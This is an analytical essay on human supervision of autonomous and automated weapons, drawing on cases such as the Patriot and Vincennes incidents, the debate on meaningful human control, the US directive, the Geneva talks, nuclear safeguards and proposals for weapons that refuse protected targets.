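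The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The navy's inquiry found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. It suggested that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

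The Vincennes crew had more time than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, but it did not help because, like the drivers in Volvo's track experiments, they acted on what they expected despite having the right information in front of them. Their failure was the reverse of automation bias, since they gave too little weight to the machine's output, whereas Patriot's operators gave it too much. Training people to be more sceptical of the machine would have been right for the Patriot operators but could have made things worse on the Vincennes.

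### Experiments with military decision aids

Accident investigations cannot establish how often people follow bad advice from a machine, because investigators rarely study the occasions when people ignored it. In a survey experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants were told they were getting advice from a human analyst, and others from an AI system. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

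People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. People's confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the task and the description of the AI's testing also affected how much they relied on AI.

This is a reason to avoid brief training that makes operators comfortable with a system without teaching them how it fails. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also tested decisions about individual aircraft, so it gives little evidence about how an operator would decide after watching a quiet screen for 23 hours.

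In two experiments, also published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images of supposed enemies and civilians and asked them to judge which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images were deliberately hard to judge, which gave people a reason to welcome a second opinion. Even so, the experiments show that asking a person to decide before hearing from the machine does not ensure an independent judgement.

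### What cars can teach weapon designers

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws lessons from cars about system design and keeping a machine controllable. She does so because researchers have studied automation for much longer than the newer, less predictable systems she calls autonomous. Automated and autonomous systems may look the same to the operator and cause similar problems.

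A weapon's interface, meaning the screens and controls a person uses to operate it, has to let the operator monitor the weapon and override it or switch it off. Puscas argues that an interface gives people control only if it is easy to use and they have enough training. She expects both conditions to become harder to meet as weapons use more machine learning. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and a system that continues to learn may stop behaving as they were trained to expect. Car owners already face a mild version of this problem when an update changes how their car drives.

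One proposed remedy is to display the reasons for the machine's conclusions. Puscas thinks this can help but warns that it also gives the operator more to interpret, which can weaken control. A detailed explanation would be of little use to a Patriot crew with 25 seconds left.

Weapons also differ from cars in what the supervisor can see. A driver can look through the windscreen and check the car's behaviour against the road. Puscas notes that operators of remote systems depend on the interface for their contact with the machine. A Patriot crew likewise sees most of the battle as symbols on a screen, and may have no independent view to check a false track against. A camera that confirmed an operator was looking at the screen would not provide one, so a weapon's supervisor also needs a second source of information, such as another radar or a reliable list of friendly flights.

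### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons. It means that people must keep enough control over an automated system to answer for what it does, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) attributes the phrase to supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Puscas, the phrase appeals to people because it concerns decisions to use lethal force and because the word "meaningful" rules out control by a person who is present but has no real influence.

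The law already contained a similar idea, "positive human control", under which American air and missile defence systems have long had to operate. Nobody clearly defined it, and Hawley says that in his experience developers confidently claimed to meet the requirement even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

According to CNAS (2014), UNIDIR described meaningful human control in 2014 as a way to approach the discussion, not a solution to its technical, legal and moral questions. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the concept more precise. They proposed that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The F-18 shootdown met neither condition,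 because Patriot did the opposite of what the director intended and the director did not understand what the order would do.

The engineer Missy Cummings, a former navy fighter pilot, argues that the debate focuses too much on control at the moment of attack. People make poor decisions under time pressure, so requiring a human decision at that moment may cause more mistakes. In 2019 she proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. People would still decide what to attack and why, but a weapon that carries out the attack on its own would have to do so better than a person in testing.

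Her criticism fits the evidence from both Patriot and the Vincennes. But certification has its own weakness, because a test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. An engagement system could have been certified for Safeguard's mission and still have been unsuitable for Patriot's. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed.

Another approach combines several kinds of control. Puscas describes three that have become common in UN discussions: limits on the weapon itself, such as the targets it may attack; limits on where and for how long it operates; and supervision while it is in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would vary the control required, using "if-then" rules based on the weapon's mission, location and method. Such a rule might let a ship's crew merely supervise defence against missiles on the open sea, but require approval of each attack near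 a city.

Unlike supervision, limits on a weapon's targets and on where it can be used do not depend on someone being alert at the right moment. Ford's restriction of hands-free driving to approved motorways works in the same way. Inspectors can also check limits on weapons more easily than they can check whether an operator's approval was "meaningful".

### The American directive

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily mean that they must approve each attack. Weapons must undergo realistic testing, and their displays must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's.

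Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before use. The directive's 2023 version created a working group to support them, but Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that it did not change the approval requirements, according to Breaking Defense. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles are exempt if they respond to attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary methods. The exemption makes sense for speed, but it lets systems resembling Patriot and Aegis avoid the extra review, although supervision has already failed in that kind of system. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's general rules on testing and training.

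Weapons that only attack targets selected by an operator are exempt too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The experiments on decision aids support examining this software more closely, since a person who nearly always accepts its suggestions adds little protection.

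The terms cause confusion even at the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update, though nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

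On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the January 2023 rules described here may change. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have also begun writing their own rules.

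### The Geneva decision

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed in Geneva to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

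The meeting's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. Campaigners said the delay would put civilians at risk, and a diplomat from a country that favours binding law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". All 128 member states must agree, so any one can block a text. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters could move faster there, but the countries that make the most weapons might not take part.

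## Weapons in which person and machine supervise each other

In the 2016 article, Smith considered machines that restrain the person, whereas debates about meaningful human control usually concern how a person can restrain a weapon. Soldiers can mistake a hospital for a barracks, or fire out of fear or revenge, and a machine might be able to stop them. Smith took no position on whether autonomous weapons are, or should be, unlawful.

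### The case for two vetoes

To Smith, meaningful human control seems to fall between full authority over an attack and the mere power to stop it. A person has to do more than let an attack proceed, but their decision does not have to be final. If an attack requires an informed human decision but that decision is not enough on its own, person and machine can each hold a veto.

Some devices already limit who can use a weapon or what it can hit. Smart guns fire only for an authorised user, and some landmines neutralise themselves. Geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to keep a device out of a mapped area, might prevent attacks on hospitals or friendly units.

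Smith worries that broad support for human control could hinder such limits. If people are the best judges of when to use lethal force, a machine that blocks their decisions looks as suspect as one that replaces them. The phrase "human control" guards against too much faith in technology but, in Smith's words, "entrenches the myth of individual infallibility". The same preference for human discretion appears in driving, where carmakers generally did not fit speed limiters or alcohol locks, although either could make roads substantially safer.

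A treaty could require a human decision for every attack and add one clause allowing machines to refuse. The ICRC (2026), which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, defines them much as the US directive does, so a device that can only cancel a strike falls outside the definition. The worry is more political than logical, because a government that disliked such devices could still use the language of human control to resist them.

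### When a limit becomes a choice

Smith then questions whether anyone can reliably distinguish a machine that limits an attack from one that starts it. A basic cluster munition opens and scatters small explosives that may go off at any time, on anything or anyone. The treaty on cluster munitions describes more advanced ones, in which each small explosive detects and attacks a single target object, and can destroy or deactivate itself. The pilot who drops them cannot remove these limits.

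Engineers could add more limits. An explosive might switch itself off when it detects a small person or lands near a hospital marked on its map, or explode only when a certain kind of vehicle passes. With enough of these limits, the pilot approves only an area and the weapon determines what to attack there, even though each limit seems to be an improvement and to leave the decision to attack with the pilot.

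Israel's Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it finds. Smith points out that this could count as an automated attack, or as a human attack on the area, with the machine limiting the attack to radars.

The two descriptions can hide a difference in how a weapon treats objects it does not recognise. Suppose an operator approves an area containing a radar, an ambulance and a farm lorry, and the software recognises the radar and the ambulance but not the lorry. A weapon programmed to attack everything except protected objects would hit the lorry, while one programmed to attack only radars would not. The first weapon is therefore more dangerous, even though it is the one described as having a "restriction".

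A better test is how much the person decided before the weapon acted. The ICRC objects that users of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The Harpy is autonomous by that standard, however its maker describes it, and so are cluster munitions that search an area for targets. A missile aimed at one building is not autonomous, even if it aborts when it detects a red cross, because a person chose the only thing it can hit. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a missile aimed at a small group of moving vehicles.

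### The arithmetic of two consents

Smith's last objection is that people who rely on a machine to refuse unlawful targets may be more willing to attack, because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Even if it does, they have left part of the decision to the machine.

With two vetoes, a wrongful attack goes ahead only if the person orders it and the machine fails to refuse:

*w* = *p* × *q*

Here *p* is the share of protected cases in which the person wrongly attacks, *q* is the share of those attacks that the machine misses, and *w* is the share of protected cases in which a wrong attack goes ahead. Suppose *p* is 2% and *q* is 10%. Then *w* is 0.2%, a tenth of what it would be with the person alone. If reliance on the machine raises *p* to 30% and *q* stays at 10%, *w* is 3%, which is worse than the 2% with no machine.

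The break-even point is *p* = 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%, so reliance would have to raise the person's error rate tenfold to cancel the machine's benefit. If the machine missed 2% or less, reliance could never make the pair worse than the person alone, because even if the person tried to attack every protected target, no more than 2% of the attacks would get past the machine.

These sums are correct only if *q* is the machine's miss rate in the cases the person gets wrong. A machine that misses 10% of all protected objects may miss half of those that also fool people, for example because smoke hides a hospital's markings from both. In that case 1% get through, so the machine prevents only half of the wrongful attacks.

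A veto can also stop attacks that should go ahead. Smith acknowledges that if the machine fails to identify a threat, soldiers could be unable to defend themselves or others. The table extends the invented example to 10,000 possible attacks, 500 on protected targets and 9,500 on lawful ones. The person would order all the lawful attacks, and the machine wrongly refuses 5% of them.

| | Person alone | Veto, person equally careful | Veto, person relies on it |
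|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks ordered | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Wrongful attacks stopped by the machine | 0 | 9 | 135 |
| Wrongful attacks carried out | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Lawful attacks refused | 0 | 475 | 475 |

When the person is careful, the machine refuses about 53 lawful attacks for every wrongful one it stops. That may be acceptable if most of the lawful attacks can wait while somebody checks, but not if they are shots at incoming missiles. Because attacks on protected targets are a small minority in this example, the machine's rate of false refusals would have to be below about 0.1% for it to refuse no more lawful attacks than wrongful ones.

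In the last column, the machine stops 135 wrongful attacks instead of nine, which makes it look 15 times as good, yet more wrongful attacks get through than before anyone installed it. To evaluate the machine, a commander would have to count the attacks people order as well as the ones it blocks.

Letting the operator override the machine would allow lawful attacks to proceed when the machine mistakenly refuses them. But an operator who finds that 475 of 484 refusals are mistaken will soon override them all, much as drivers learn to dismiss false alarms. A compromise is to require a second qualified person to approve each override. That takes time, so it suits planned strikes better than self-defence.

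The size of the reliance effect is unknown. A rise from 2% to 30% is a deliberately severe example, and soldiers who face prosecution for unlawful attacks have reason to stay careful. Military devices that already block some of their users' actions offer some evidence on when a machine's veto works and whether users accept it.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to fit locks to all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) shows that the order covered weapons held for American forces as well as for allies. These locks, later known as permissive action links, keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code.

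The people holding the weapon cannot use it without the code, but the lock does not assess the target. It enforces a veto held by more senior people, so it is a weaker precedent for Smith's proposal than it first appears.

The weapon's safety system is a closer match. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a barrier that isolates the parts needed for detonation from electrical energy, and two switches, called stronglinks, that control whether energy can pass through it. One unlocks only when a person enters a coded signal that the weapon cannot store. The other unlocks when sensors detect the expected flight path, such as a missile's climb out of the atmosphere and its return. In an accident such as a lorry fire, the warhead receives neither signal.

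Under American rules, an accident must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation in a weapon that has not received its enabling signals. Two independent switches make this easier to achieve, because if each failed in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one in a million. A fierce fire could destroy both switches together, so designers add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs to detonate. It breaks at a lower temperature than the switches, which disables the weapon before they fail.

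This double veto works, but the machine's task is easy. It checks whether the warhead is flying as expected, which would be hard for an enemy to fake and requires no judgement about who is on the ground. The check is also unlikely to encourage reliance, since no president would order a launch more readily because the warhead checks its own trajectory.

Smith cites the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who says the US Air Force, especially the command in charge of its bombers, generally opposed technical safeguards such as these locks early in the Cold War because they might make the weapons harder to use. The same command reportedly set its missiles' launch code to eight zeros, though the Air Force denies this. If the story is true, the lock did not really restrain the crews, and a service that resented a machine's veto over ordinary weapons could defeat that veto in a similar way.

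### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

In 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. It then rolled upright and climbed by itself. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's account for the US Air Force's magazine, credits the recovery to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS.

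The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since late 2014. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 550.

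The designers of the Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, they had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The system waits until after that moment but acts while the aircraft can still clear the ground. Pilots can switch the system off, so their trust was essential. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms mattered most to their trust.

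Lyons and colleagues also warn of the kind of reliance that concerns Smith. Pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. This helps pilots trust the system, but it could also help them judge how much more risk to take. The researchers did not measure whether pilots do this, which could be tested by comparing how low and how steeply they fly with the system on and off.

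Auto GCAS is good evidence that, under favourable conditions, military pilots will accept a machine that overrides them. The ground does not move and is not camouflaged, and pilots almost never want to hit it, so the machine does what the pilot would have chosen. A weapon that blocks an order to fire does the opposite of what its operator has just chosen, so the operator will find it much harder to accept, even if it is equally reliable.

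### Weapons that refuse protected targets

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose that software in ordinary missiles and bombs should abort an ordered strike if it detects a protected site, a sign of surrender or a protected symbol such as a red cross. They contrast this with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that assesses whether a robot's proposed attack would comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. That assessment involves weighing military advantage against harm to civilians, which they think is much more prone to error than recognising a short list of things not to hit.

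A veto of this kind would be most useful when the weapon has newer information than the operator. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. The operator's decision to strike the bridge may have been sound, but a bomb with a suitable sensor could detect the train and turn away. The operator has also already chosen a specific target, so the weapon is not choosing among everything in an area.

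An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon would respond only to protected objects missing from its targeting data. If planners knew about a hospital near the target and had judged the strike lawful, the hospital would not trigger an abort. This should reduce false refusals, but it would also keep the weapon from correcting planners who had misjudged a site they knew about.

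The enemy could also alter a genuine symbol so that software doesn't recognise it. In one experiment, researchers put markings resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a speed limit sign every time. Another team tested software that first finds the sign in a wider scene, as a weapon would have to, and the software made no errors on the same images. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but want more research, and they would publish the code and images so that others could find weaknesses.

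They conclude that the case for such weapons holds even if enemies develop countermeasures. This is right only if people remain as careful as before instead of relying on the veto, because a disabled veto would then leave the weapon no worse than an ordinary one. In the invented example, where people do rely on the veto, an enemy who blinded the software would raise *q* to 100%, and 30% of protected targets would come under attack instead of 2%.

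*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a different remedy, a protective sign that machines can read at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. This sign would be harder to fake than a painted one. But medical teams would need the equipment and a working signal, and a weapon that accepted only authenticated signs might not treat a hospital marked only with a flag as protected.

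Armed forces will also want to know who decides what a weapon refuses to do. A related question arose this year in the dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to Lawfare, the government says it feared that undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products could endanger troops and civilians, while Anthropic says the Pentagon punished it for protected speech. In one of the company's two lawsuits, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The court held that the defence secretary had not exceeded his authority (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In the other lawsuit, a judge sided with Anthropic.

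The case concerns a supplier's limits on its product, whereas an army could specify and test its own veto. Still, it suggests that commanders will not accept a veto they cannot predict, so an army would need to know exactly what its weapons would block and why.

### Machines that watch the operator

Smith suggested dual supervision for weapons, modelled on a car that checks whether its driver is alert. The military equivalent would monitor operators and respond when they are tired, distracted or overloaded, perhaps by alerting a colleague or taking over some of their work.

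In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested ways for an automated system to take over tasks from a person and return them. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer, including tracking a moving circle and answering radio calls. When an aviator's estimated workload became too high or too low, the system used either a forced handoff, in which it took over or returned a task without asking, or a voluntary one, in which it suggested the change and let the aviator decide.

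When handoffs were voluntary, aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately. Displays that explained the system's actions and the reasons for them increased the aviators' workload. The best combination was a voluntary handoff with little explanation, which supports the earlier doubts about showing busy weapon crews a machine's reasoning.

The system used a model to estimate the aviators' workload from the tasks on the screen, rather than measuring their state. Vogl and colleagues consider live readings of heart rate, pupils and brain activity too noisy, and too different from one person to another, to control automation yet. Such a model would give the same estimate for a fresh operator and one who had been awake for 20 hours if both were doing the same tasks, so it could not detect fatigue as a driver monitoring system is meant to.

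Requiring consent also has a limit, because an unconscious pilot cannot agree to a handoff and an absorbed one may not notice the offer. A sensible design would seek consent when there is time and take control without it only in an emergency, as Auto GCAS does. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to help fighter pilots divide their attention between their other tasks and supervising an autopilot that manoeuvres the jet.

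### Which lessons from cars carry over?

Driver monitoring depends on several features of driving that people take for granted, many of which are missing in war.

| Condition | Cars | Weapons | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Slow down and stop | Hold fire | For planned attacks, but not urgent defence |
| Time | Seconds to warn the driver, then slow down | Hours before some strikes, seconds against missiles | For long watches and planned attacks |
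| Visible object of attention | The road | Often symbols on a screen | Poorly; checking what the operator consulted is untested |
| Frequent feedback | On every trip | Rare attacks, often with uncertain results | Only in training |
| No adversary | Nearly always true | False | No |
| Crash data | Many crashes, patchy mileage | Few cases, many of them secret | For accidents, but hardly for combat |
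| Outside regulator | In many countries | States review their own weapons | Untested |

A car that gets no response from its driver can slow down and stop, which is usually safer than carrying on. Holding fire is an even better default for a planned strike on a building, because the strike can probably be carried out later. But holding fire against an incoming missile may result in the deaths of the people the weapon is defending. Patriot became nearly useless against ballistic missiles when it lost its authority to fire, and a machine that wrongly withheld permission would have the same effect. Calling off a weapon already in flight also requires somewhere harmless for it to come down.

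The time available divides the cases in much the same way. A hands-free car can take half a minute to go from a warning chime to braking, which is longer than a crew might have to deal with a ballistic missile. But air-defence crews also spend long hours when nothing happens, and checking that the operator is awake is the part of driver monitoring most likely to work in a control room. A camera that detected closed eyes and woke the operator, or called for a replacement, would do much the same job as in a car and would not interfere with any decision to fire.

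Judging whether an operator is paying attention to the right thing is much harder. An operator can stare at a false track without learning that it is false. But a commander, unlike a carmaker, can list the sources to check before each attack, and the machine could block firing until the operator had opened every one. Operators may well learn to click through the list without reading it, as drivers learned to nudge the wheel without looking up. Planting an occasional contradiction in training exercises would show whether they do.

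Drivers find out quickly when they have misjudged a bend, and engineers can adjust a warning after thousands of false alarms. But a soldier whose weapon blocks a shot may never learn whether blocking it was right. Without that feedback, soldiers cannot tell how far to trust the weapon, and its designers cannot tell whether to make it stricter. Exercises can provide the feedback, but only for situations that planners anticipated.

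The presence of an enemy weakens the comparison with cars most. Some drivers trick their own car's sensors, but nobody on the road is systematically looking for objects that the car will misclassify. An enemy has good reason to look for them and to reuse whatever works. The miss rate measured in testing may therefore rise once the weapon is in use, while its operators learn to trust it and relax. This differs from the valley of degraded supervision, in which people relax as the machine improves.

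The history of Auto GCAS shows that military safety data can be good enough to settle an argument. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an accident analysis that, according to Shapiro, was missing a crucial part. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had no denominators. After adding flying hours, he showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. American crash reports for Level 2 cars still lack the equivalent figure, miles driven. But the Air Force was counting its own aircraft and dead. Nobody keeps a comparable count of protected people whom soldiers correctly decided not to attack, so the *p* in the two-consent formula is unknown even when soldiers decide without a machine.

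Researchers could use simulators to measure how relying on a weapon to refuse wrongful attacks affects how often crews order them. They could give similar crews the same realistic targets, tell half the crews that the weapon will refuse to attack protected targets, and compare how often each group orders such an attack. If reliance raised the rate from 2% to 30%, a few dozen protected targets per group would probably reveal it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would require about 1,100 per group, even if every decision were independent. Because the crews would know that nobody could die, the results would be more useful for comparing designs than for predicting behaviour in war.

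Someone would also have to require such a test. Carmakers answer to regulators, crash investigators and rating programmes outside the company. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states review new weapons themselves, and the choice of method is deliberately left to them. Galliott and Scholz note that adding a veto to an existing weapon would require a new review of both the software's decisions and the weapon's performance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) calls for an international agreement to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict others. The Geneva talks could lead to such an agreement.

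The division of responsibility for American nuclear weapons is a partial substitute for an outside regulator. The Department of Defense holds the weapons for most of their lives, but an agency of the Department of Energy designs them, and the two departments share responsibility for safety under a 1983 agreement. Under a similar split for weapons with a machine veto, an agency other than the service that wants the weapon would run the reliance test, because that service has little reason to look for a result that would delay the weapon.
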